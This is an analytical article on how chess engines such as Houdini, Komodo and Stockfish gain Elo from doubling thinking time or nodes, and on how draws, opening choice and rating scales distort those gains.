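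Rating gains should be compared one ply at a time if every ply multiplies the search time by the same factor. According to a comment in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth*, the fair comparison for 6 plies against 5 is instead 12 against 10, since both increase the depth by a fifth. By that standard Fritz shows no decline, because its last two gains add up to 185 points, more than the 159 it gained from 5 to 6 plies. But going from 10 to 12 plies multiplies the search time twice, not once as going from 5 to 6 does.

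That condition matters, but Heinz's tables contain no search times or node counts to check it. If Fritz needed four times as many nodes for each extra ply at the shallow end and only twice as many at the deep end, its peak gain of 169 points would have taken two doublings and its last gain of 84 points only one, or about 84 points per doubling in both cases. The lower factor is plausible, since Schröder estimated a branching factor of roughly 2 for ProDeo, another of his programs. The matches show that each extra ply gained Fritz less rating, but an experimenter had to vary the time itself to find out whether each doubling also gained less.

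## Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish measured over many doublings

Schröder recalls in *Experiments* that around 2011 or 2012, chess programmers realized how many games a reliable test needs and began checking changes to their programs with 10,000 to 20,000 very fast games. Matches of that size also made it possible to measure the rating gain from doubling thinking time over many doublings.

In 2013 Diogo Ferreira published the results of games between copies of the engine Houdini 1.5a searching 6 to 20 plies. He looked for the gain per ply at which the scores predicted by the Elo curve came closest to the real ones, and arrived at about 66 points. He assumed the same gain at every depth, so the figure doesn't show whether the gain shrinks as depth increases. It is also hard to convert into a gain per doubling of thinking time, since an extra ply may have taken fewer doublings at 20 plies than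 at 6.

### Houdini 3 at fixed node counts

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos avoided this problem by fixing the number of nodes per move. Searching twice as many nodes takes about twice as long, so doubling the nodes approximates doubling the time. In each match, one copy of Houdini 3 searched twice as many nodes as the other. The last column below gives the share of decisive games that the copy with more nodes won.

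| Nodes per move | Games | Gain in Elo | Draws | Share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 5,000 | 303 | 16% | 92% |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 5,000 | 280 | 18% | 91% |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 5,000 | 237 | 23% | 89% |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 5,000 | 208 | 27% | 87% |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 5,000 | 179 | 33% | 85% |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 5,000 | 156 | 38% | 84% |
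| 256,000 against 128,000 | 2,000 | 136 | 43% | 82% |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 2,000 | 134 | 47% | 84% |
| 1.0 million against 512,000 | 2,000 | 115 | 51% | 83% |
| 2.0 million against 1.0 million | 1,000 | 93 | 57% | 81% |
| 4.1 million against 2.0 million | 1,000 | 79 | 61% | 78% |
| 8.2 million against 4.1 million | 1,000 | 78 | 64% | 81% |

The twelve gains add up to almost 2,000 points, and more than two thirds of that comes from the first six. With 5,000 games per match, the margin of error is about 8 to 11 points, so the early decline is far too large to be due to chance. At the bottom of the table the margin is about 13 points, which is too wide to tell whether the last three gains are levelling off or still falling.

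The share of decisive games fell clearly over the first six matches and much less after that, while draws kept rising. Laskos at first assumed the ratio of wins to losses would stay constant at longer times. He then saw signs of a slow decline, and after adding the twelfth match he called the matter "still a bit of mystery".

He also derived a rule of thumb, in which N is the number of nodes per move:

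Elo per doubling ≈ 18,100/(ln N)²

If N is the slower copy's node count, the rule gives 313 points for the first match and 78 for the last. For the matches in between, it is off by up to 17 points. Laskos used a similar fitted curve to estimate the gain from a doubling at the longer time limits of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), on which volunteers rate engines against each other. He expected about 70 points at 40 moves in 4 minutes, 55 at 40 moves in 40 minutes and 25 at 40 moves in a week.

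### Komodo 9.3 from ten seconds to 43 minutes

Andreas Strangmüller in effect tested one of those predictions with a different engine. He published the results in 2016 in *Doubling of time control*, under the name fastgm, and Laskos called the series the new reference on the subject. Komodo 9.3 played itself on a single 3.5 GHz processor core, without endgame databases and without thinking on the opponent's time. Each match had 3,000 games, two from each of 1,500 openings, with colours reversed. In the shortest games, each side had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and each step doubled both.

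| Seconds per game | Gain in Elo | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 144 |
| 40 against 20 | 133 | 277 |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 389 |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 490 |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 583 |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 656 |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 715 |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 766 |

The copy with twice the time scored 69.6% in the first match and 57.3% in the last. The margin of error on each gain, calculated with the formula that ignores draws, is about 13 points. This gives a range of 131 to 157 points for the first match and 38 to 64 for the last, too far apart for the gain per doubling to be constant. Between neighbouring matches, only the drops from 133 to 112 and from 93 to 73 are larger than the margin of error on the difference, about 18 points.

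Komodo's gains shrank with each doubling of thinking time, which Heinz's Fritz matches could not show. Because the gains were measured per doubling of time, changes in the time needed to search each extra ply can't explain the decline. The gain from the last doubling is also close to Laskos's estimate from Houdini. He had predicted about 55 points at the level of the CCRL list with 40 moves in 40 minutes, which is where he placed Komodo's longest games.

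Dann Corbit, one of the first to reply, thought the table exposed a flaw in the Elo model, because an engine with an hour to think is obviously stronger than one with a second. Sven Schüle answered that each figure is only the difference between two copies of the engine one doubling apart. When he added the figures up, as in the last column, the total rose with every doubling.

Computing time limits how many doublings such a series can cover in practice. If a game lasts 60 moves and both sides use all their time, the final match takes about seven months on one core. A match with the thinking time doubled once more would take over a year.

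### Stockfish 9 by time and by depth

Schröder ran shorter matches with Stockfish 9 but also gave one copy four or eight times as much time as the other. The table shows how many points the copy with more time gained.

| Slower copy's... base time for 40 moves | Games at twice the time | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 | 189 | 253 |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 94 | 170 | 215 |
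| 1 minute | 500 | 83 | 144 | 173 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 66 | 111 | 152 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 46 | 90 | |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 52 | 101 | |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 45 | | |

Schröder concluded that "the end is nowhere in sight", but his last three rows support this only weakly. The 45-point gain comes from 100 games with 67% draws, so its margin of error is almost 40 points either way. Together, the three rows give a gain of roughly 47 points, plus or minus 20. That is clearly below the 109 points at the top of the table, but the margin is too wide to tell whether the gain had stopped falling.

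Matches in which one side had four or eight times as much thinking time test whether the gains from single doublings can be added together. The three doublings from 15 seconds to 2 minutes gained 109, 94 and 83 points, or 286 in all, but the direct match showed a gain of only 253. From 30 seconds to 4 minutes, the sum is 243 and the direct result 215. At four times the time, the sum is 5 to 14 points too high in four rows and 4 points too low in the 10-minute row. The sum is too high in six of the seven comparisons, although some of them share matches and no single gap clearly exceeds its margin of error. Komodo's total of 766 points may therefore be larger than a direct match would show.

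Schröder also had Stockfish 9 play itself at depths one ply apart, up to 31 plies against 30. The first two extra plies gained 23 and 20 points. The gain then climbed to 254 points for the ninth ply, before averaging 92 per ply between depths 10 and 20 and 31 per ply between depths 20 and 30. The gain climbed at first because Stockfish prunes heavily in shallow searches. Schröder's much weaker program ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched 4 plies, and it fell behind only when both searched 10.

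Stockfish 17 searches about 1.67 times as many nodes for each extra ply between depths 10 and 20, and 1.26 times as many between depths 20 and 30. If Stockfish 9's node count grew at the same rates, it gained about 124 rating points per doubling in the lower range and 94 in the upper.

The upper figure is about twice what Schröder measured at long time controls. The two would agree if each ply between 20 and 30 multiplied the search by about 1.58 instead of 1.26. That is quite possible, since the 1.26 comes from one position and a much later version of Stockfish. The time matches deserve more weight because they need no conversion. The result of converting the depth matches depends heavily on the factor used, since 31 points per ply equals about 47 points per doubling with a factor of 1.58 and about 94 with 1.26.

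ProDeo's gains per ply are easier to convert into gains per doubling, because Schröder estimated its branching factor at roughly 2, so each extra ply takes about twice as long. ProDeo gained 429 points from its second ply and an average of 87 points per ply from its fourteenth to its sixteenth.

### Stockfish 8 on the hardware of the past

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke slowed an engine down instead. He started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302 on an old Athlon processor at 40 moves in 15 minutes. That is 22.5 seconds per move, or 17.5 million nodes at 777,000 nodes per second. His own computer was ten times as fast and could search that many nodes in about 2.2 seconds. He then played a series of matches, halving the search each time.

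| Thousand nodes per move | Rating | Gain from the doubling that led there |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | 14 |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 20 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 28 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 35 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 108 |
| 546 | 3097 | 67 |
| 273 | 3030 | 53 |
| 137 | 2977 | 175 |
| 68 | 2802 | 86 |
| 34 | 2716 | 277 |
| 17 | 2439 | 201 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 335 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | |

The 14-point gain at the longest thinking time comes from only 100 games, so it is weak evidence that the gains from doubling are running out. Even if three quarters of those games were draws, the margin of error is about 34 points either way, so the true gain could be about as large as the 45 to 50 points that Komodo and Stockfish 9 gained in their longest games.

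The starting position may also have lowered the top figures. The command Hippke printed loads no opening file, so the games presumably all began from the normal starting position, where strong engines draw more often than from most alternatives.

Further down, the gains go from 53 to 175, back down to 86, then up to 277. Hippke increased the number of games to 1,000 in the second half of the ladder, too many for chance to produce such swings. The clock is a possible cause. If he kept halving the time limit, the copy with the least time had about half a millisecond per move, and small delays in the computer would have mattered a great deal. Laskos avoided this problem by limiting nodes instead of time, and his gains fall smoothly.

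A later match is strong evidence that Stockfish still had much to gain from doublings beyond 17 million nodes. John Kominek had Stockfish 11 play itself at 537 million nodes per move against 268 million. The copy with more nodes won 122 games, drew 487 and lost 39, a gain of 45 rating points, plus or minus about 13. He used shuffled starting positions that produce fewer draws than the normal one, so his figure and Hippke's are not strictly comparable.

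The gain from a doubling depends on the program as well as on how well it already plays. Stockfish 8 gained about 200 points from a doubling at a rating of 2238. Houdini 3 gained 156 points at a rating near 2500, if it was rated about 3200 at 4 million nodes, as Hippke assumed. Belle gained only about 100 points per doubling at around 2000 to 2300. The rating scales differ, but hardly by enough to explain Belle's smaller gain.

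Hippke wanted to find out how far chess software had lagged behind hardware, which he calls the "hardware overhang". To put dates on the ladder, he collected Stockfish 8's speed on old processors: 1,000 nodes per second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999, and 71 million on an AMD processor from 2021. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997, whereas the PC programs of the day reached it around 2006. His first attempt, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), used instructions per second instead of nodes and concluded that a 486 processor, available in 1994, would have been enough.

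Hippke's figures would even allow an earlier date. The ladder passes 2860, the rating he gives for Kasparov in 1997, at about 86,000 nodes per move. The 386 from 1989 would search that many in a minute and a half, half the average time for a tournament move. But the dates are much less certain than the shape of the curve. Hippke warns that matching nodes to years before 2000 could be off by "a factor of a few". He also had to recompile Stockfish for the oldest processors, and ratings from engine lists are not calibrated against human players.

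### Where the gains might end

If the gains keep shrinking fast enough, their sum is finite and an engine's rating has a limit. Laskos fitted his Houdini gains with the curve a/(b·xᶜ + 1), where x is the number of the doubling. The sum is finite only if c is greater than 1. With his fitted values, the limit was about 1,700 points above Houdini's rating at 40 moves in 40 minutes, and he put the perfect engine at 4870 on the CCRL scale.

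Another forum member, Ajedrecista, added up 50 million terms of Laskos's simpler rule of thumb and got a limit of 4541 or 4593, depending on where he started. The two formulas describe the same twelve matches, but their limits are about 300 points apart. Under the rule of thumb, half of the remaining gain comes after another 26 doublings, or roughly 70 million times as much thinking time, so no feasible match could check that part of the curve.

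For Komodo, Ajedrecista tried a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped growth curve that levels off at an upper limit. As he explained in *Doubling of time control*, he first converted Komodo's total gains into expected scores against the 10-second copy and then fitted

score = α·exp(−β·exp(−γ·T))

where T is the number of doublings and α the highest score the curve can reach. Setting α to 100% made the fit overshoot Komodo's total by 195 points after eight doublings. He then took the average of the values of α that the eight data points implied, 99.31%, and the fit became much better. A score of 99.31% corresponds to about 863 points. That limit counts from the 10-second game, so Komodo would have had only 97 points left to gain after its eighth doubling.

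The limit is very sensitive to α. After eight doublings, Komodo's expected score against the 10-second copy is 98.8%, leaving only 1.2 percentage points for any further gain. An α of 99.0% would put the limit at 798 points, and an α of 99.5% would put it at 920.

Simpler curves fit the Komodo gains at least as well. The first two rows below are fits to Strangmüller's eight figures, and the ratings start from 3260, which Laskos assigned to Komodo's longest games.

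| Assumed pattern | Largest miss on any one gain | Points left after eight doublings | Limiting rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gain is 13.6 points smaller | 4 | 62 | about 3320 |
| Each gain is 14% smaller | 9 | 327 | about 3590 |
| Gompertz curve | 10 | 97 | about 3360 |

The curves all fit each match result to within its 13-point margin of error, so the data are consistent with Komodo gaining anywhere from 60 to more than 300 further points. Other curves would widen that range.

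Laskos's own guess was that Komodo would gain nothing from a doubling once it reached a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, and that every self-play game would then end in a draw. He estimated that reaching that point would take about 30 more plies of displayed depth. Three years later, in November 2020, Martin Luzian pointed out that Stockfish 12 on eight processors was already rated about 3700 on the CCRL blitz list. It had lost only 13 of its 1,390 games there.

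It reached that rating mainly through a better program, so its rating does not show how much Komodo would have gained from extra time. It does show that a limit of 3360 for Komodo, even if correct, would not have been the highest rating possible in chess.

De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, put Stockfish 17.1 at almost 3800 in blitz and 3600 in rapid games, and asked how both could be right. Kominek replied that the two lists are separate pools of players with no games connecting them. Engines make more mistakes in fast games, which widens the differences between them, so the top engines on the blitz list are rated further above the rest. The best engine's blitz rating has reached the range that Laskos named, but its rapid rating has not.

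Kominek also described an experiment that casts doubt on any rating limit inferred from self-play. He rated several versions of Stockfish in a common tournament at up to 262,144 nodes per move, and above that had each version play only itself. Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000 and showed no sign of levelling off. Versions 12 to 15.1, which use a neural network for evaluation, levelled off around 3600. Yet Kominek is sure that version 15.1 would beat version 10 decisively at equal node counts. He found that the newer versions could always secure a draw in some of the openings, which limits how well a stronger copy can score against a weaker one. If 40% of the games are certain draws, for instance, even a copy that wins all the others scores 80% and gains no more than 241 points.

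Kominek's largest searches are small by tournament standards. He estimates that an engine on the best modern hardware searches about 2³⁷ nodes per move in a classical game, eight doublings more than in his last match. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubling the speed, but another participant disputed this.

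By then, Laskos had given up on general forecasts. He wrote in reply to Luzian that the gain from a doubling depends on the openings, the pool of opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. He also wrote that he would no longer name a rating for the perfect engine, mainly because he thought perfect play does not determine a rating.

He imagined a complete endgame database covering all 32 pieces, which would give the true result of every position. A player using it would never make a losing move in a drawn position, but would choose among drawing moves without regard to how difficult they were for the opponent to answer. With Black, it might never beat Stockfish 12 from the normal starting position, while a later, imperfect version of Stockfish could win occasionally.

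If all the opponents are rated 3000, a perfect player that draws every game also gets a rating of 3000. Another perfect player that steers them into errors might win half its games and draw the rest, which is a score of 75% and a rating of about 3190. Neither player makes a mistake that changes the result, and both would get different ratings against a different pool of opponents.

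## Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 with extra time, and the effect of draws

As thinking time increased in the self-play matches of Houdini 3 and Stockfish 9, draws became more common and the Elo gain per doubling fell. The higher draw rate may account for part of that fall, so extra time may still improve the engines' moves more than the Elo figures reflect.

### How draws shrink a rating difference

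Draws reduce the Elo gain from extra time even when the engine's advantage in decisive games stays the same. Suppose an engine wins three quarters of its decisive games against a copy of itself that has half the thinking time. If there are no draws, it scores 75%, a gain of 191 Elo. If half the games are draws, it scores 62.5%, a gain of 89 Elo. If 90% are draws, it scores 52.5%, a gain of 17 Elo.

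The Stockfish project gives a similar example on its website. An engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 has beaten its opponent convincingly, but its score of 58.5% amounts to only 60 Elo. Without the draws, its score would amount to 391 Elo. In the forum discussion *Elo points gain from doubling time*, H. G. Muller attributed the problem to the Elo model's assumption that results depend only on the rating difference. He wrote that the model "pretty much loses its meaning" if conditions at high ratings are drastically different from those at low ratings.

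If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, as most chess players believe, engines that play almost perfectly will draw nearly every game against each other, and extra time will win them few extra points. The small Elo gain correctly reflects these results, but it doesn't mean that the extra time hardly improved the engine's moves.

Schröder's October 2021 results, in *Time odds matches* on rebel13.nl, can be used to separate the two effects. He had eleven engines each play a copy of itself with twice the time, from balanced openings. The table shows six of them, at an average of 1 second per move against 2 and at 8 seconds against 16. The share of decisive games won by the copy with more time can be calculated from the scores and draw rates.

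| Engine | Approximate rating | Gain, 1 to 2 seconds | Draws | Share of decisive games | Gain, 8 to 16 seconds | Draws | Share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 39% | 78% | 112 | 44% | 78% |
| ProDeo 3.1 | 2800 | 127 | 45% | 83% | 88 | 58% | 80% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 58% | 88% | 64 | 69% | 79% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 65% | 86% | 54 | 76% | 82% |
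| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 76% | 81% | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 84% | 84% | 24 | 89% | 81% |

In the fast games, Stockfish 14 gained less than a third as much rating from extra time as Fruit, a far weaker engine, but it won a larger share of its decisive games. Draws account for the whole difference between their gains.

Draws also account for most of the decline within a single engine. Stockfish 11's gain fell from 88 to 54 points as the thinking time increased. If it had kept winning 86% of the decisive games, the higher draw rate alone would have cut the gain to 62. The other 8 points were lost because it won a smaller share of the decisive games. The last two shares for Dragon and Stockfish 14 are much less certain, because each comes from fewer than 30 decisive games.

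Some testers leave out draws when they calculate ratings. A participant in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws* called this rating "WILO" and expected that gains measured this way would not shrink with more time, and might even grow. Stockfish 11's results suggest the opposite, since its wins per loss fell from about six in the fast match to between four and five in the slow one.

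### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

Testers can also reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favour one side. The Stockfish project scales its engine's evaluation so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. At 0.0, a draw is almost certain. From an opening evaluated near 1.0, a slightly better engine may win with the favoured side where a slightly worse one would only draw.

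The engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, so each gets the better side once. If they are equally strong, they will usually win one game each or draw both, so the pair ends 1–1. A stronger engine often wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, scoring 1.5–0.5.

Unbalanced openings distort the Elo scale in a different way. An engine that wins every pair 1.5–0.5 scores 75%, a lead of 191 Elo. To score higher, it has to win games from the worse side, which is much harder. Elo differences between engines therefore start to shrink again as the score approaches 75%.

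The Stockfish developers use a measure that avoids much of this problem. Let W₂ be the number of pairs an engine wins 2–0 and W₁ the number it wins 1.5–0.5, and let L₂ and L₁ be the pairs it loses by the same scores. Then

normalized game-pair Elo = 100·log₁₀((2·W₂ + W₁)/(2·L₂ + L₁))

Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 in a match of 35,840 game pairs, with equal time and balanced openings. Stockfish 17 won 3,139 pairs by 2–0 and 16,012 by 1.5–0.5. It lost 610 by 0.5–1.5 and 6 by 0–2, and the other 16,073 were level. Counting 2–0 and 0–2 pairs twice, the fraction is 22,290/622, or about 36, which gives a result of 155 points.

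The formula excludes level pairs, whether they consist of two draws or one win each. Using different openings changes the number of level pairs a great deal but the ratio of won to lost pairs much less, so the developers call the measure nearly independent of the openings.

Stockfish's game-pair Elo points are not the same size as ordinary Elo points, and other testers calculate game-pair Elo differently. For one set of 20,000 games, the testing site NextChessMove lists 106 standard Elo and 232 game-pair Elo, the second calculated by applying the ordinary Elo formula to each pair as if it were a single game. The Stockfish formula gives 129 for the same games. The weaker engine won 2,260 of the games but only 312 of the 10,000 pairs.

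A drawback of ignoring level pairs is that the measure can stay high even when both engines play almost perfectly and extra strength rarely changes a result. An engine that wins ten pairs out of a million and loses one, all by 1.5–0.5, gets 100 points, the same as one that wins 10,000 out of 11,000 and loses the rest.

### Stockfish 14 with up to eight times the time

The Stockfish developers used both scales to compare two versions released three years apart. Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and Stockfish 14 had the same time or four, six or eight times as much. They repeated the series with a base time of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and played each matchup with both balanced and unbalanced openings. Each of the 16 matches had 35,840 pairs of games, for a total of more than 1.1 million games. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead.

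| Base time | Stockfish 14's time | Elo, balanced | Elo, unbalanced | Normalized, balanced | Normalized, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Equal | 108 | 165 | 155 | 185 |
| 10 seconds | 4 times | 11 | 42 | 23 | 40 |
| 10 seconds | 6 times | −5 | 7 | −11 | 7 |
| 10 seconds | 8 times | −15 | −18 | −38 | −17 |
| 60 seconds | Equal | 72 | 164 | 205 | 221 |
| 60 seconds | 4 times | 19 | 88 | 100 | 98 |
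| 60 seconds | 6 times | 12 | 63 | 68 | 69 |
| 60 seconds | 8 times | 7 | 46 | 48 | 50 |

Eight times the time is three doublings. In the fast games with balanced openings, Stockfish 14 went from 108.5 Elo behind to 15.0 ahead. That is a gain of 123.5 points, or 41 per doubling. In the slower games it went from 71.6 behind to 7.1 behind, a gain of 64.5, or 21 per doubling. The developers published the leads but not these averages. The same arithmetic for the other columns gives:

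| Measure | Average gain per doubling from 10 seconds | Average gain per doubling from 60 seconds | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced | 41 | 21 | 48% |
| Elo, unbalanced | 61 | 39 | 36% |
| Normalized, balanced | 64 | 52 | 19% |
| Normalized, unbalanced | 67 | 57 | 15% |

With balanced openings, the gain per doubling fell by almost half in Elo but by only a fifth on the normalized scale for the same games. This suggests that the Elo scale causes more than half of the decline. The rest is too large to be chance, because the normalized averages fell by 12 and 10 points, each with a margin of error of about 3.

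In the Stockfish matches, unbalanced openings raised the gain per doubling from 41 to 61 Elo in the fast games and from 21 to 39 in the slower ones. These increases were smaller than one suggested in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, where a participant guessed that a doubling worth 36 Elo with ordinary openings might be worth 100 or more with seriously unbalanced ones.

The averages also hide differences within each series, which appear when the first two doublings are separated from the third:

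| Stockfish 14's time per game, without the added time per move | Elo, balanced | Elo, unbalanced | Normalized, balanced | Normalized, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 seconds, per doubling | 49 | 62 | 66 | 72 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 59 | 61 | 57 |
| 60 to 240 seconds, per doubling | 26 | 38 | 52 | 61 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | 12 | 42 | 53 | 48 |

In the slower games, the Elo gain halved with balanced openings but rose slightly with unbalanced ones. The rise probably comes from the 75% barrier. With equal time, Stockfish 17 won 81% of the unbalanced pairs by 1.5–0.5, a 75% score that corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo. Its measured lead of 164 Elo was already close to that barrier and understated its advantage, so Stockfish 14's first extra minutes reduced the measured lead by less than they reduced the real advantage.

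The normalized gains also differ by type of opening. With balanced openings, the gain stayed at 52 or 53 points in the slower games, but with unbalanced ones it fell from 61 to 48. The normalized scale shows a smaller decline than Elo, but it doesn't establish the exact shape of the curve. Both series also measure Stockfish 14 against a different engine, so the gains may differ from those in self-play.

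### Why the time odds rise from 6 to 16

The developers also report equivalent time odds to avoid choosing a scale. This is the multiple of Stockfish 17's time that Stockfish 14 needs for an even match. They give about 6 for the fast games and 16 for the slower ones.

The first figure agrees with the match results. Stockfish 14 matched Stockfish 17 when it had between four and six times as much time with balanced openings, and between six and eight times as much with unbalanced ones. The second figure requires an extrapolation, because in the slower games Stockfish 14 was still behind with eight times as much time. It trailed by about 50 normalized points, and the last doubling had gained it about 50, so one more should bring it roughly level.

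To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needs a number of doublings equal to its rating deficit at equal time divided by its gain per doubling. With balanced openings, that is 155/64, or 2.4 doublings (5.3 times the time), in the fast games and 205/52, or 3.9 doublings (15 times the time), in the slower games.

Both numbers in the division changed in the longer games. Stockfish 17 made better use of the time, so its lead grew, and Stockfish 14 gained less from each doubling. If only the lead had grown, the time odds would have risen from 6 to about 9, and if only the gain had shrunk, to about 8. Together the two changes raised the odds to 16, because each extra doubling multiplies the time by two. Diminishing returns therefore explain only part of the rise.

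In ordinary Elo with balanced openings, by contrast, Stockfish 17's lead shrank from 108 points to 72, so Stockfish 14 appeared to catch up in longer games. Henk Drost had warned against this kind of conclusion in *NNUE at LTC*. Stockfish 11 led the engine Ethereal 12.25 by 253 Elo in one-minute games but by only 170 in one-hour games. Other engines showed the same pattern, so either Stockfish 11 made unusually poor use of extra time or the Elo scale was compressing the differences. Drost recommended comparing the time odds at different speeds instead.

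Longer games can widen the rating gap between versions as well as narrow it. The Stockfish developers ran matches of 40,000 games at 10 and 60 seconds per game. With the longer time, version 8's lead over version 7 grew from 96 Elo to 100 and version 9's lead over version 8 grew from 58 to 69, but version 10's lead over version 9 shrank from 71 to 66.

According to the Stockfish 17 announcement, users who upgrade from version 14 can analyze games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. The results of the fast games match that figure, while those of the slower games suggest a considerably larger speedup for longer analysis.

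An older match gave the newer program a much bigger handicap. In about 2014, a chess writer ran Komodo 8 on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a program from 2006, on a quad-core desktop computer. In his test, Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search the starting position to 20 plies. Komodo still won the match 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

Taken at face value, the result suggests that Shredder would have needed more than 50 times the computing power, or 5.6 doublings, to match Komodo. But the match had only six games, because the tester had to enter the moves by hand. If the two programs had been equally strong, Komodo would have had a one in sixteen chance of winning all four decisive games. The match also provides little evidence about the value of a doubling, since the programs differed in much more than speed.

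### Nine versions of Stockfish with a 20% handicap

The Stockfish developers also ran a tournament of versions 7 to 15 at 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 per move. Each version entered twice, once with the normal time and once with "20% time odds". The two times must have differed by about 20%, although it is unclear whether one copy had 20% more or the other 20% less. If one copy had had only a fifth of the other's time, the gap would have been much larger than the roughly 40 Elo seen for the older versions, since in another test a speedup of just 16% had gained Stockfish 32 Elo at 10 seconds per game.

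| Version | Unbalanced openings | Three-move openings | Eight-move openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 7 | 38 | 38 | 33 |
| Stockfish 9 | 39 | 41 | 37 |
| Stockfish 11 | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Stockfish 12 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Stockfish 13 | 28 | 32 | 25 |
| Stockfish 15 | 25 | 25 | 26 |

The margins of error are 4 to 7 points. Depending on what the 20% means, 40 Elo corresponds to 120 to 150 Elo per doubling of thinking time, and 25 Elo corresponds to 80 to 95.

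From version 7 to version 11, Stockfish became more than 200 Elo stronger without losing any of the benefit of extra time. That benefit began to decline with version 12, which introduced the neural network. Similarly, in Schröder's matches, Stockfish 11, which has a hand-written evaluation, gained more than twice as much from a doubling of thinking time as Stockfish 14. A better evaluation may already account for some of what an engine previously had to find by searching.

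The decline was about as large with unbalanced openings as with the others, so draws are not an obvious explanation. But the tournament made a small difference at the top more likely, because Stockfish 15 played mostly against much weaker versions and would have beaten them easily with either amount of time. A little extra time can add few points in such one-sided matches, especially near the 75% barrier.

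### Draw rates at the top

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game match on powerful hardware. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, 81 games were drawn in season 14 (2018–19), 78 in season 20 (2020–21), 50 in season 25 (2023) and 36 in season 29 (January to April 2026). Stockfish won the season 29 match 59–41, with 41 wins and 23 losses.

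The choice of openings probably explains the fall in draws. Worse play can't explain it, because the engines became much stronger over those years. TCEC starts its games from uneven positions and has the engines play each one from both sides. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), Jeroen Noomen selected the openings for season 27, and the engines had almost no freedom to deviate from them. The draw rate was 47%, and games typically lasted almost four and a half hours.

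Draws increase with both strength and time on rating lists, where testers did not choose openings for the same purpose as TCEC. In *Experiments*, Schröder counted 65% draws among engines rated around 3300 at 40 moves in 4 minutes, and 75% among engines with that rating given ten times as long. For engines rated around 3400, the rates were 67% and 85%, though the 85% comes from only 203 games.

Correspondence chess comes closest to unlimited thinking time. Players have days for each move and may use engines. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. By 23 August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them draws, according to Tani's (2026) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* to the International Correspondence Chess Federation. Some of the remaining games could still be won, and draws may be overrepresented among the finished ones, because players can agree to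 a draw early whereas a win may take many more moves. Still, when both players have strong engines and plenty of time, either side now rarely wins from the normal starting position.

### Do top engines still gain from a doubling?

Blass, who claimed that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubling the speed, put the earlier gain at about 70 Elo. That figure is realistic. In an older test by the Stockfish developers, a copy of Stockfish with 480 seconds per game won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5 against a copy with 60 seconds. It gained 218 Elo over three doublings, or about 73 per doubling.

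A forum member called syzygy replied that if doubling the time gains nothing, then halving it loses nothing, so one could keep halving it forever without weakening the engine. This argument refutes the claim that doubling gains nothing only if the claim is meant to hold at every thinking time. An engine can gain almost nothing from a doubling in a four-hour game and still lose a lot when its time drops from ten seconds to five. Syzygy and Muller both accepted that the gains must disappear as play approaches perfection.

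The claim is wrong at short thinking times for every engine in the tests above. Stockfish 14 gained 38 Elo when its time doubled from 1 to 2 seconds per move, even with balanced openings and 84% draws. The claim is closer to the truth at longer times. When the developers doubled Stockfish 14's time from 240 to 480 seconds per game, it gained 12 Elo with balanced openings (with a margin of error under 2 Elo) and 42 Elo with unbalanced openings.

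Two reports from 2021 support Blass, but neither is strong evidence. In *SMP SF Formula*, a tester found that Stockfish gained little from running on 60 processor threads instead of one. In *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns*, Schröder described a match by Mark Young between two copies of Stockfish 14, each running on 32 threads. One had 5 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and the other had 60 minutes plus 60 seconds per move. All 12 games were draws.

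Twelve draws do not rule out a sizeable gain. If the copy with more time won 22% of its games and drew the rest, it would still draw 12 games in a row about one time in twenty. That copy would score 61%, which corresponds to an advantage of 78 Elo. Twelve times as much time is 3.6 doublings, so Young's result is compatible with a gain of up to about 22 Elo per doubling.

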